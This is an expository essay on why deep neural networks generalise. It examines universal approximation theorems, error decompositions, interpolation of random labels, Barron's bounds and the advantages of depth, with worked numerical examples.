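# Why deep networks generalise: universal approximation, smoothness and regularisation as explanations

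## What has to be explained when a network does well on new data?

A deep neural network is a computer model that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the name of the object in it, through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training adjusts the numbers inside the network, called weights, until its outputs match a collection of examples with known answers. Generalisation is success on examples outside that collection. Many networks often do well on new examples even though they have enough weights to memorise every training example, and classical statistics would predict that such models do badly. Three common explanations are that networks can approximate any function, that the functions they learn are smooth, and that regularisation prevents overfitting. Regularisation is a family of additions to training that restrain the network, and overfitting means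 fitting accidents of the training examples that do not recur elsewhere.

### The network and its training

The basic design is the feedforward network, which Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, build up from single neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant b, and applies a fixed function σ to the total:

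σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

A popular choice for σ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers as they are and replaces negative ones with zero: σ(z) = max(0, z). Neurons that share the same inputs form a layer, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The final layer only computes a weighted sum. Without the ReLUs, the whole network would be equivalent to a single weighted sum, however many layers it had. The ReLUs let it compute a function made of straight pieces joined at creases, and changing the weights moves the creases.

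Even a small network can have many more weights than its dataset has images. CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset, contains 60,000 colour images in ten classes. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, which makes it a list of 3,072 numbers. A network with one intermediate layer of 512 neurons and ten outputs has about 1.58 million weights and constants, or about 26 per image.

Training usually starts from random weights. A loss function assigns a penalty to the difference between the network's output and the right answer, and the training loss L is the average penalty over the training examples. Gradient descent works out in which direction the loss falls fastest and moves all the weights, written together as θ, a small step that way:

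θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here ∇L is the gradient, the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each weight, and η sets the size of the step. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual version, estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time. Because the update uses only training examples, good results on other examples need a separate explanation.

### Training error, true risk and the gap between them

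Any explanation of why a network does well on new data needs an assumption about where that data comes from. The standard assumption is that the training examples and the new ones are drawn independently from the same unknown probability distribution. The true risk R(f) of a function f is its expected error on a new example from that distribution, and its training error S(f) is its average error on the training examples. The generalisation gap is R(f) − S(f). Because the distribution is unknown, practitioners cannot compute the true risk directly, so they estimate it by the error on a test set kept out of training.

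Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, call the common source a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature, but one that is not in doubt in the present puzzle. The puzzle concerns only data that fit this assumption. Photographs from an unfamiliar type of camera may not fit it. Adversarial examples, which are images altered, often imperceptibly, to make the network fail, also fall outside it. A network with a low true risk can still go wrong on both kinds of image.

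A network interpolates when it fits every training example exactly, including any with wrong labels. It is overparametrised when it has more adjustable weights than it needs to fit the training data. Its weight norm measures the overall size of the weights, usually as the square root of the sum of their squares. Two networks of identical design have the same number of weights, but one may have a norm a hundred times larger.

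The gap between training error and error on new data can be small even when both errors are large, as Sterkenburg and colleagues point out. A program that labels every CIFAR-10 image "cat" is useless, but its gap is close to zero. Because the ten classes are of equal size, it is wrong on about 90% of the training images and about 90% of new ones. A network that fits every training image and errs on 5% of new ones is a much better classifier, although its gap is larger, at five percentage points. A guarantee of a small gap therefore guarantees good prediction only if the training error is also low.

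An interpolating network has zero training error, so its generalisation gap equals its true risk. If the labels contain mistakes, this gap can be large even when the network predicts well. Suppose that one label in ten is wrong at random, in both the training data and new data. Even an ideal predictor will disagree with about 10% of new labels, so a network that has fitted all its training labels must have a gap of at least ten points. The essay *Do we know why deep learning generalizes yet?*, written around 2022, describes "benign overfitting" as zero loss on noisy training data with a true risk near the best attainable. *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (Jakubovitz, Giryes and Rodrigues, 2018) reports the usual understanding that a model generalises well when it has learned an underlying rule and has not memorised its training data. Benign overfitting doesn't fit this description,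 because the network has both learned the rule and memorised the data.

### Three sources of error

In 2007 Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, divided the error of a trained model into parts with different causes. Their division compares four functions:

- B, the best possible predictor for the source of the data;
- F, the best function that the chosen family can express, here the functions available to a given architecture;
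- M, the member of the family with the lowest training error;
- T, the function that training actually returns.

The excess of the trained network's true risk over the best possible one is then

R(T) − R(B) = [R(F) − R(B)] + [R(M) − R(F)] + [R(T) − R(M)]

The intermediate terms cancel, so the equation holds exactly. The approximation error, R(F) − R(B), remains even with the best weights. The estimation error, R(M) − R(F), comes from choosing a function by its performance on a finite sample. The optimisation error, R(T) − R(M), comes from training that stops short of the minimum. In the classical account, a larger family of functions reduces the approximation error but raises the estimation error, which more examples reduce.

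The review by Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, uses a related inequality that shows where the generalisation gap comes in. For any comparison function g in the family,

R(T) − R(g) = [R(T) − S(T)] + [S(T) − S(g)] + [S(g) − R(g)]

The middle bracket is at most the optimisation error, which the review measures on the training data. The outer brackets are the gap for the trained network and the gap, with its sign reversed, for the comparison function. Each is at most the largest absolute gap of any function in the family, which the review calls the statistical error. The excess risk is therefore at most the approximation error plus twice the statistical error plus the optimisation error.

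Both versions have the same problem with overparametrised networks, because many settings of the weights fit all the training examples but give different predictions on other inputs. Bottou and Bousquet assume for simplicity that M is unique. When it isn't, some of the fitting functions may predict well and others terribly, so the estimation error has no definite value until we know which one training selects. In the worst-case inequality, a single function that fits the data and predicts badly is enough to make the statistical error large. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it select one fitting function over another, and most of the puzzle about overparametrised networks concerns that selection.

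### The usual explanations

Universal approximation addresses the approximation error. In Petersen and Zech's version, networks with one layer of neurons can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs as closely as one likes. The theorem guarantees that a large enough family of networks contains a good function, but it does not determine which function a network will learn from a finite sample, so Petersen and Zech treat generalisation as a separate question. Introductions for other fields often discuss the two together. *A trans-disciplinary review of deep learning research for water resources scientists* (2017) begins its discussion of generalisation with the theorem, says that many people are nonetheless intrigued by how well such massive networks generalise, and reports that most attribute this to large datasets, regularisation and layered architectures.

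Smoothness is relevant to the estimation error. A function is smooth, in the loose sense common in this debate, when a small change in the input makes only a small change in the output. If two similar training images have the same label, a smooth function will tend to give that label to images between them too. Rosca, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *A case for new neural network smoothness constraints*, call smoothness "a useful inductive bias which aids generalization". The 2022 essay gives a fuller version, in which training favours smooth functions and most real datasets are themselves fairly smooth. The point about datasets matters because a preference for smooth functions would do harm if the right answers changed abruptly between neighbouring inputs.

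Regularisation is also supposed to reduce the estimation error, though it may reduce accuracy on the training data. Weight decay, for example, adds a multiple of the squared weight norm to the training loss, so gradient descent has to balance fitting the data against keeping the weights small. Bottou and Bousquet note that a penalty of this kind serves the same purpose as a fixed limit on the complexity of functions in the family, with the strength of the penalty adjusted in place of the limit. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) says that conventional wisdom attributes small gaps between training and test error either to properties of the model family or to regularisation, and sets out to show that neither is enough to explain them.

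All three explanations leave the optimisation error aside. The training loss of a deep network is not convex, so gradient descent has no general guarantee of reaching the lowest point, yet it commonly gets there or close to it. Why it does so is a second puzzle, connected to the puzzle of why networks generalise because the path that training takes may also determine which of the many functions that fit the data the network ends up with.

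### What a good explanation must do

An explanation of generalisation must distinguish networks that generalise from networks that do not. Zhang and colleagues found that standard image networks easily fit training labels assigned at random, which cannot help them label new images. A property that is the same whether the labels are real or random, such as the architecture or the number of weights, cannot account for the difference by itself. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) formalises this requirement. It argues that one account has to cover both memorising and generalising under the same set-up, so any informative bound on the gap between training and test performance must depend on more about the dataset than its size. Universal approximation is therefore not a sufficient explanation, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that "expressivity alone is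 not a generalization explanation".

The explanation must also hold for networks that people actually train. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* collects criteria for a theory from earlier work, including that it apply to real networks and not to altered copies, noisy variants or infinitely large idealisations. Read strictly, that would exclude most of the existing mathematics, which seems too harsh. A simplified model can reveal a mechanism, which researchers must then find in ordinary networks. The simplified model can differ greatly from those networks. Jiao and colleagues, for example, give guarantees that control approximation, statistical and optimisation error together, but for networks made of many small subnetworks in parallel, trained by a modified gradient descent that has been proved to converge. They leave reducing the dependence on particular architectures and training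 constraints to future work.

Finally, an explanation must state its assumptions about the data. The no-free-lunch theorems show that no method learns well from every possible source of data, so an explanation that covers only the network is incomplete. Some authors focus mainly on the data. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025), a philosophical essay, looks for the explanation in features of the data that successful networks exploit, including scale invariance and higher-order correlations (statistical patterns that involve several parts of an input at once).

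A precise, correct proof does not necessarily meet these demands. The universal approximation theorem has one, yet it also holds for a network that has memorised random labels. The 2022 essay goes further and argues that a generalisation bound differs in kind from a scientific theory, because its proof settles whether it is true and it makes no prediction that an experiment could refute. This is slightly overstated, since researchers can test whether networks with lower bounds have smaller gaps. The essay concedes this and adds that most bounds do poorly on that test. The opposite danger is a narrow, ad hoc hypothesis fitted to one surprising experiment. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) warns against such hypotheses and recommends using surprising results to refine broader theories.

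### How far researchers agreed in 2026

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that such a theory is on its way, though they admit that "we have no unified scientific framework" for why or how networks perform so well. They expect it to resemble theories in physics and call it learning mechanics. It would follow the weights through training and predict averages over many weights and examples, and experiments would test those predictions. It would give up the worst-case guarantees of classical statistics. Their evidence includes simplified networks whose training can be solved exactly, and the regular way in which test loss falls as networks, datasets and computing budgets grow. No existing framework can reliably predict how steeply the loss will fall.

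Simon and colleagues consider it settled that deep networks are expressive enough, but they think it is still unclear how training selects a good function from such a large family. They think the current statistical answer, an implicit bias towards simple functions, captures something important, and they list its exact form as an open problem. Researchers have identified the bias precisely only in highly specific settings. They also disagree about which measure of simplicity training is supposed to favour. Candidates include the length of the shortest program, the size of a circuit and the weight norm. Simon and colleagues expect the answer to depend on the structure of natural data as well as on the training process.

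Others were less confident. *Quick paper review*, a response to the paper on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, doubted that present theory is as useful as the paper's authors believe. In July *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still listed the tendency of larger networks to generalise better among the facts that contradict classical intuitions. The sharpest objection came in August from Sterkenburg and colleagues, who challenged the answer that Simon and colleagues find promising. Classical theorems connect the simplicity of a whole family of functions with a small gap, but Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that no such theorem exists for the simplicity of the single function that training returns. They argue that relying on simplicity here means making a substantive assumption without stating it, and that nobody has defended that assumption.

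## What does the universal approximation theorem say, and does it bear on new data?

The standard version of the universal approximation theorem concerns a network with a single layer of neurons between its inputs and its output, called the hidden layer. With k hidden neurons, the network computes

g(x) = β₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + βₖσ(wₖ·x + bₖ)

Here w₁·x + b₁ is the first neuron's weighted sum plus its constant, β₁ is that neuron's weight in the output, and σ is called the activation function. Suppose that σ is continuous and is not a polynomial. Then:

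*For every continuous function f, every closed and bounded region K of inputs, and every tolerance ε > 0, there are a number k and a setting of the weights such that |g(x) − f(x)| < ε for every x in K.*

The network depends on the target function and the tolerance, so no single network approximates everything, and a more complicated target or a smaller tolerance may take more neurons. The error stays within the tolerance at every point of K, not just on average, but there is no guarantee outside K. The statement of the theorem includes no training examples or training procedure.

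### From sigmoids to any non-polynomial function

Several groups proved versions of the theorem in the late 1980s. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, took K to be the unit cube and σ to be any continuous sigmoidal function, meaning one that tends to 0 for large negative inputs and to 1 for large positive ones. The proof is by contradiction. If networks could not get close to some continuous function, then by a standard result of functional analysis there would be a nonzero weighting of the points of the cube, positive in some places and negative in others, under which every network averages to zero. Multiplying a neuron's weights by a huge number turns its sigmoid into a step, so this weighting would have to total zero on each side of every plane through the cube. Cybenko shows that only a weighting that is zero everywhere does that, which is a contradiction.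 The proof doesn't give the network's weights or the number of neurons it needs.

Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White published a proof for arbitrary "squashing" functions in the same year. Hornik (1991) then dropped the sigmoid shape and required only that σ be continuous, bounded and not constant. In *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function*, Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993) proved that networks are universal if and only if σ is not a polynomial, even if σ has certain kinds of jumps. Their theorem directly covers the ReLU, which is unbounded.

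One half of their proof is short. If σ is a polynomial of degree m, every neuron outputs a polynomial of degree at most m, and so does the sum of any number of neurons. A network with σ(z) = z² therefore cannot get arbitrarily close to x³, however wide it is. For the other half, take a smooth σ that is not a polynomial, and a single input x. The expression

[σ((w + h)x + b) − σ(wx + b)] / h

is itself a network with two neurons. As h shrinks, it approaches the derivative of σ(wx + b) with respect to w, which is x·σ′(wx + b), and at w = 0 this is just a constant times x. Higher derivatives give x², x³ and so on. Because σ is not a polynomial, one can always choose b so that the constant in front isn't zero. Networks can therefore imitate any polynomial, and polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a closed interval, as Weierstrass proved in 1885. Activation functions with creases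 or jumps need an extra smoothing step.

### Building a function out of bumps

ReLU networks allow a more direct construction. Three ReLU neurons make a bump:

T(x) = [ReLU(x − c + h) − 2ReLU(x − c) + ReLU(x − c − h)] / h

All three neurons output zero to the left of c − h. From c − h, the first neuron makes the output rise until it reaches 1 at x = c. The second neuron then turns the slope downwards, and the third flattens the output once it returns to zero at c + h. The result is a tent of height 1 and width 2h.

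A network can approximate a continuous function f between 0 and 1 by adding up tents centred at 0, h, 2h, …, 1, each multiplied by the value of f at its centre. Between two neighbouring centres, only the tents at those centres are above zero, and their unscaled heights sum to 1, so the output is a weighted average of the two values of f. If h is so small that f changes by less than ε over any distance up to h, the output is within ε of f everywhere. For a function whose slope stays between −5 and 5, a spacing of 0.002 keeps the error within 0.01. This takes 501 tents but only 503 neurons, because neighbouring tents share their creases.

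With several inputs, Leshno and colleagues first reduce the problem to one dimension. They use the known fact that sums of functions that each depend on a single weighted sum of the inputs can approximate any continuous function. The product of two inputs, for instance, is

xy = [(x + y)² − (x − y)²] / 4

and tents can handle each square separately. The difficulty is how many such pieces a target needs: Cybenko suspected that most problems would take "astronomical numbers of terms".

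### Transformers and rounded arithmetic

Later work extends the theorem to current architectures. Transformers, the design behind large language models, process a sequence of items, and their attention layers combine information from different positions. According to *Transformers Are Universally Consistent* (2025), Yun and others proved in 2019 that transformers can approximate functions from sequences to sequences on a bounded region, provided the input includes each item's position. *Universal Approximation Theorem for a Single-Layer Transformer* (2025) reports that one attention layer with a simple feedforward network is enough under suitable conditions.

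*Transformers Meet In-Context Learning* (2025) constructs a transformer whose weights depend only on a general class of functions. Given examples of one function from the class in its input, the transformer computes how to combine a set of fixed features to predict that function's other values, with no further training. The theorem shows that weights exist with which a transformer approximates a learning procedure, but it does not establish whether ordinary training finds them.

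Real computers also depart from the original theorem, because they store only finitely many numbers and round the result of each operation. Rounding makes the result stronger in one respect. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proved that, for inputs between −1 and 1, a network in floating-point arithmetic can match the rounded version of any target exactly, even if the target is discontinuous. This is possible because there are only finitely many inputs to fit. *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) extended this to hardware that adds numbers in any fixed order and computes activation functions slightly inaccurately. Four layers are enough for most activation functions used in practice.

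Universality in floating-point arithmetic differs from the classical theorem. Cosine is not a polynomial, so it is universal in exact arithmetic. Park and colleagues show that its rounded version is not, because on a moderately wide range of inputs no such network can give different outputs for zero and for the smallest positive number. Conversely, Hwang and colleagues show that the identity function σ(z) = z is universal in floating-point arithmetic. With exact numbers, a network that uses it can only compute a weighted sum plus a constant, but rounding errors let it do more. Since a network can acquire universality through rounding errors, universality is unlikely to explain why ReLU networks do well on new photographs.

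### From existence to learning

The early papers were mostly clear about their scope. Cybenko writes in his summary that the results "focused only on existence", and Leshno and colleagues warn that their paper "does not concern learning". Hornik is less careful in his abstract, where he describes continuous mappings that "can be learned", although the theorem establishes only that networks can approximate them.

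Research on robust image classifiers shows that people can fail to find a good network even when one exists. A classifier is provably robust if one can prove that small changes to the pixels will not alter its answer. Hwang and colleagues report that ordinary networks exceed 99% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the best provably robust ones stay below 63%. Yet they prove that for any ideal robust classifier, there is a floating-point network that gives the same answers and whose robustness a standard method can verify. The shortfall therefore can't come from a limit on what networks can express. It must come from how people find networks, which the theorem doesn't address. The essay *Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap* adds that researchers have constructed fractal-like functions that deep networks can express efficiently but do not learn in practice.

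The theorem also leaves open how many examples a learner needs. The tent construction is a little like learning in that it uses only the values of f at the centres of the tents, but whoever builds the network must know how quickly f can change in order to choose a small enough spacing. They also need the value of f at every centre, which means 501 values in the example above. A training set may not include those points, and it doesn't guarantee anything about f outside its examples.

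The freedom between training points is easy to see in a small case. Suppose that the training inputs are x = 0, 1, 2 and 3, and that the right answer is always y = x. A plain network computes x. A spiked network computes

x + 40[ReLU(x − 0.25) − 2ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(x − 0.75)]

The added term is a tent of height 10 between 0.25 and 0.75, where there are no training examples. Both networks have zero training error, but at x = 0.5 the plain network outputs 0.5 and the spiked one outputs 10.5. If new inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 3, one in six falls in that interval. With squared error, the plain network's true risk is zero and the spiked network's is about 5.6. Replacing 40 with 4,000 would raise the output at 0.5 to 1,000.5 and leave the training error at zero.

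The four examples do not favour the plain network. If the spiked function had produced the right answers, the four examples would be the same, and the plain network would be the one with a true risk of 5.6. The universal approximation theorem applies equally to both functions, because both are continuous. Preferring the straight line requires an inductive bias, which the theorem does not provide.

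Other universal families leave the same freedom. The polynomial

x − (32/3)·x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

also passes through all four training points and also equals 10.5 at x = 0.5. Lookup tables are universal as well, since one can divide the region into tiny cells and store a value for each. A table that holds only the four training answers and returns zero everywhere else has perfect training accuracy and is useless for other inputs. *Approximation is expensive* draws the natural conclusion that universality cannot tell us what distinguishes neural networks from polynomials or lookup tables.

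### Any labels on n points with 2n + d weights

The theorem covers a whole region of inputs but gives no size for the network. Zhang and colleagues argue that what a network can express on a finite sample matters more in practice, and for that they give an exact size. For any n distinct points with d inputs each, and any n labels, some ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights fits every label exactly. The network has the form

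c(z) = w₁ReLU(a·z − b₁) + … + wₙReLU(a·z − bₙ)

All n neurons share the same direction a, which accounts for d of the weights. The other 2n are each neuron's own threshold b and output weight w.

We start the construction by choosing a direction a along which no two of the points coincide. Almost any direction works, because each pair of distinct points rules out only the directions perpendicular to the line between them. Projecting the points onto a gives n different numbers, which we sort as x₁ < x₂ < … < xₙ. We then choose thresholds so that b₁ < x₁ < b₂ < x₂ < … < bₙ < xₙ.

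Only the first neuron is active at x₁, because the other thresholds are higher, so we can set w₁ to give the first label. At x₂ the first two neurons are active, and since w₁ is already fixed, we choose w₂ to make up the remaining difference. Each later neuron corrects the output at its own point without changing the output at earlier points. The weights therefore solve a system of linear equations whose matrix has entries ReLU(xᵢ − bⱼ). That matrix has only zeros above its diagonal and positive numbers on it, so there is exactly one solution for every list of labels.

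For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, with labels coded as numbers, this comes to 103,072 weights. The smallest network in the CIFAR-10 experiments by Zhang and colleagues had about 1.2 million. An earlier construction needed on the order of n times d weights, or around 150 million here.

The recipe works equally well for true and random labels, and it can produce strange functions even when the labels are right. Take the four points on y = x again, with thresholds at −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. The output weights are then 0, 2, −2 and 2, and the network computes a kind of staircase that passes through all four points but outputs 0 at x = 0.5 and 17 at x = 10. If each threshold is instead 0.1 below its point, the weights become 0, 10, −90 and 810. This network also fits the points perfectly, but it outputs −70 at x = 2.9. Gradient descent does not follow this recipe, so these examples don't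 predict what a trained network will do. But they are evidence that having enough weights to fit the data, or even fitting correct labels perfectly, does very little to determine a network's outputs on new inputs.

### The case for universality

One version of the theorem does concern new data. Leshno and colleagues restate another of Hornik's results from 1991, which measures the distance between functions as an average over any chosen distribution of inputs. Suppose the training and test data come from that distribution, and let B again be the best possible predictor. Under squared error, the true risk of a network g exceeds that of B by exactly the average of (g(x) − B(x))² over new inputs. Hornik's result implies that a large enough network can make this average as small as one likes, so the approximation error can shrink towards zero. Cybenko's theorem for classification is less useful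 here because it limits the volume of the region where the network is wrong but not its location, and a region of tiny volume could still contain many of the images that people actually take.

Low approximation error is also necessary for low true risk, because no choice of weights can remove approximation error. Networks with σ(z) = sin z and no constants b, an example from Leshno and colleagues, cannot approximate some functions well. Every such network satisfies g(−x) = −g(x), so it outputs 0 at x = 0, where the cosine equals 1. If the target is the cosine and inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the best of these networks outputs zero everywhere, with a mean squared error of about 0.73. More data or better training would not reduce this error, but giving each neuron a constant would.

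A restricted family has an advantage, though, when it suits the problem. A straight line has only two adjustable numbers, so the four training points on y = x determine the whole line, including its value at 0.5. In a universal family, the four points don't constrain the value at 0.5, because for any value there, some network fits all four points and outputs it. Universality ensures that the family contains a good function, but it also makes the learner's choice harder to explain, because the same family contains every bad way of fitting the data.

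A more promising defence of approximation theory considers how many neurons a network needs. *Approximation is expensive* argues that networks are particularly well suited to smooth targets and, if they are deep, to targets that can be computed in a sequence of simple steps. It adds that the assumptions that make approximation efficient also lead to better generalisation. If so, approximation theory may help explain generalisation, but through results on how many neurons particular kinds of target require, which the universal approximation theorem does not specify.

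## How large must the approximating network be, and what does depth add?

The number of neurons in the tent construction grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With one input between 0 and 1, a spacing of 0.1 takes 11 tents. With d inputs, the centres form a grid of 11ᵈ points, which is about 26 billion for ten inputs and about 10¹⁰⁴ for a hundred. This growth is one form of the curse of dimensionality, and the number of training examples needed can grow in the same way. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, so nobody could build an image classifier on such a grid.

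### The cost of arbitrary smooth functions

Smoother functions need fewer pieces. Suppose a function and its partial derivatives up to order r never exceed 1 in absolute value. In a cell of width h, a suitable polynomial matches the function to within about hʳ. For an error of at most ε, the cells can be about ε^(1/r) wide, and it takes about ε^(−d/r) of them to fill the d-dimensional unit cube.

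DeVore, Howard and Micchelli (1989), in *Optimal nonlinear approximation*, proved that a very broad class of methods cannot do better. Such a method describes each function f by W numbers and then rebuilds an approximation from those numbers by a fixed rule. The rule may be a neural network with the W numbers as its weights. The only condition is that the numbers change continuously as f changes. If the method comes within ε of every function of smoothness r, then

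W ≥ c·ε^(−d/r)

where c does not depend on ε. Ignoring constants, a tolerance of 0.1 with r = 2 takes 10⁵ parameters for ten inputs and 10⁵⁰ for a hundred.

The reason is a theorem of Karol Borsuk about spheres. Divide the cube into qᵈ cells and put a smooth bump in each, pointing up or down. The bumps can be about q⁻ʳ high, since taller ones would break the limit on the derivatives. Their heights are qᵈ independent numbers. If W is smaller than qᵈ, Borsuk's theorem implies that any continuous choice of parameters gives the same W numbers to some function f in this family and its negative −f, where f has at least one bump of full height. The method therefore builds the same approximation for both. At the top of a full-height bump, f and −f differ by twice the bump's height, so the error for one of them is at least the bump's height. Getting below an error of about q⁻ʳ therefore takes at least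 qᵈ parameters, which is ε^(−d/r) again.

Without the continuity condition, the theorem would be false, because a single real number has infinitely many digits and could encode all the bump heights at once. No computer could use such a code. Cohen, DeVore and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Stable Nonlinear Approximation*, similarly require numerical stability because they want methods that people can implement. But trained networks need not satisfy the continuity condition. Yarotsky (2016), in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, points out that the best weights generally change discontinuously as the target changes, even in shallow networks.

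Yarotsky's results show how much smaller a network could be if its weights may jump as the target changes. When the weights vary continuously with the target, a ReLU network whose depth grows like log(1/ε) can approximate every function of smoothness r with about ε^(−d/r)·log(1/ε) weights, which matches the 1989 bound up to a logarithmic factor. If the weights may jump, a fixed architecture still needs at least about ε^(−d/(2r)) of them. *Optimal approximation of continuous functions by very deep ReLU networks* (2018) proves that networks can nearly reach the corresponding lower limit for continuous functions, but only if their depth grows almost in proportion to the number of weights. *The phase diagram of approximation rates for deep neural networks* (2019) extends the faster rate to every r. In the example above, halving the exponent reduces 10⁵ parameters to about 300 and 10⁵⁰ to 10²⁵,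 so the curse of dimensionality is weaker but remains.

### Barron's functions

These lower bounds concern the hardest functions in a large class, and a smaller class may be much cheaper. Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, found one by writing the target as a combination of waves. If f̂(ω) is the amount of the wave with frequency ω, define

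C = ∫ |ω|·|f̂(ω)| dω

This constant, C, is large when the function has a lot of rapid oscillation. Barron proved that for every m, some network with one hidden layer of m sigmoidal neurons has a mean squared error of at most (2ρC)²/m on a ball of radius ρ, for any distribution of inputs within the ball. The exponent of m does not depend on the number of inputs.

The proof treats the target as an average over infinitely many neurons. If we draw m of them at random from the right distribution and average their outputs, the expected squared error falls as 1/m, as in an opinion poll, whatever the number of inputs. At least one selection must do as well as that expectation. This works only if the neurons' inner weights suit the target. Barron shows that if we fix m features in advance and adjust only their output weights, the squared error for the worst function in the class cannot fall faster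 than m^(−2/d), where d is the number of inputs. With a hundred inputs, reducing that lower limit tenfold takes 10⁵⁰ times as many features, while reducing Barron's error bound for networks tenfold takes ten times as many neurons.

Barron's result is consistent with the 1989 theorem because his condition becomes more demanding as the dimension rises. On a bounded region, C is guaranteed to be finite if the function has continuous derivatives up to order d/2 + 2, or order 52 for a hundred inputs. When r is about d/2, the bound ε^(−d/r) is about ε⁻², which matches Barron's rate, since an error of ε is a squared error of ε².

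C can also depend on the dimension d. For the bell curve exp(−|x|²/2), C is at most √d. With a hundred inputs and a ball of radius 1, 40,000 neurons guarantee a mean squared error of at most 0.01. If C were 2ᵈ, the same guarantee would take about 6 × 10⁶² neurons. Barron warns that C is typically exponential in d for functions that depend only on the distance from the origin, although the bell curve is an exception. *Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap* overstates the problem by describing C as growing exponentially with the number of inputs, without qualification. C does not depend on d for a function that varies in only one direction, and it often stays moderate for sums and products of well-behaved functions.

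Later work on a single hidden layer has changed the exponent very little. According to Welper (2026), in *Barron Smoothness for Layers in Deep Neural Networks*, the best rate for the unsquared error of ReLU networks is m^(−1/2 − 3/(2d)), so for a hundred inputs the exponent is 0.515 where Barron had 0.5. Welper describes the theory for deep networks as less developed and looks to depth for a larger class of affordable targets, not for a faster rate. The paper treats each layer as a random sample from an infinitely wide one. For layers of widths m₁, …, m_L, the smallest expected loss of the sampled network is the smallest possible value of

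B₁²/m₁ + … + B_L²/m_L

plus much smaller terms, over all infinitely wide networks that fit the target perfectly. Each B measures how much the neurons in its layer vary, with more weight on variation to which the loss is sensitive. For one hidden layer, B is a slightly less demanding version of Barron's constant. The formula gives the sampling error almost exactly and applies to transformers too. It still leaves open which targets have small values of B, and the dimension can hide there just as it can in C.

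### What depth adds

In 2015 Matus Telgarsky showed how much depth can save, using a single tent of height 1 over the inputs from 0 to 1:

T(x) = 2ReLU(x) − 4ReLU(x − 0.5) + 2ReLU(x − 1)

Applying T to its own output doubles the number of tents. As x goes from 0 to 0.5, T(x) rises from 0 to 1, so T(T(x)) forms a complete tent. As x goes from 0.5 to 1, T(x) falls back to 0, and T(T(x)) forms a second tent. Each further application doubles the number of tents again, so k applications produce a sawtooth of 2ᵏ straight pieces with only 3k neurons in k layers.

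In a network with one hidden layer and one input, each neuron adds at most one bend to the graph, so a network with m neurons has a graph of at most m + 1 straight pieces. The sawtooth crosses the height ½ 2ᵏ times. A shallow network whose error is less than ½ everywhere must also cross that height at least 2ᵏ times, and each straight piece can cross it only once, so the network needs at least 2ᵏ − 1 neurons. For k = 20, the deep network has 60 neurons and the shallow one needs at least 1,048,575.

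Few people need to approximate a sawtooth, but Yarotsky used it to build ordinary functions. Write Tₛ for the tent applied s times. Then

x² ≈ x − T₁(x)/4 − T₂(x)/16 − … − Tₖ(x)/4ᵏ

with an error of at most 4^(−k−1) between 0 and 1. Nine applications bring the error below one millionth, with 27 neurons if every layer also connects directly to the output. A single hidden layer needs more than 350 for the same accuracy, because a straight line over an interval of width h misses x² by at least h²/8 somewhere. Squares again give products, and products give the local polynomials that approximate smooth functions.

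Yarotsky also proved that, at any fixed depth, the number of neurons must grow at least as a power of 1/ε if the target has continuous second derivatives and is not simply a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. If depth can grow, the square function needs only about log(1/ε) neurons. Depth therefore allows high accuracy with far fewer neurons for such functions, but it doesn't remove the exponent d/r for arbitrary targets with many inputs. *Approximation is expensive* lists many other families of functions that favour deep networks and describes most of them as too specific to say much about realistic problems, though they all break down into simpler subtasks.

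### Targets built from parts with few inputs

Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues made this idea precise in *Why and When Can Deep-but Not Shallow-Networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality* (2017). Suppose that a function of eight inputs has the form

f = h₇(h₅(h₁(x₁, x₂), h₂(x₃, x₄)), h₆(h₃(x₅, x₆), h₄(x₇, x₈)))

Each part h takes only two inputs, although f depends on all eight. A tree of this kind with d inputs has d − 1 parts. If each part has smoothness r, a deep network with the same tree of connections needs on the order of (d − 1)·ε^(−2/r) parameters. The 2 in the exponent is the number of inputs to each part. For a network with one hidden layer, the general guarantee is still about ε^(−d/r) parameters.

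The deep network approximates each part separately, so it solves d − 1 easy problems instead of a single very hard one. Errors in the early parts pass through the later ones and may grow. With a hundred inputs, the tree has seven levels. If each part can at most double an error in its inputs, the final error is at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 64 = 127 times the error of a single part. For a final tolerance of 0.1 with r = 2, each part then needs about 1,270 parameters, again ignoring constants. The whole tree needs about 126,000, compared with the bound of 10⁵⁰ for arbitrary functions.

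### From approximation to prediction

A small network can also help with new data, because a limited sample can determine its weights more reliably. Suppose that there are n training examples with some noise in their answers. For arbitrary targets of smoothness r, a suitable network with W weights has a squared approximation error of about W^(−2r/d). The estimation error grows roughly as W/n, because additional weights can fit more of the noise. The two are equal when W = n^(d/(2r + d)), which gives an excess risk of about

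n^(−2r/(2r + d))

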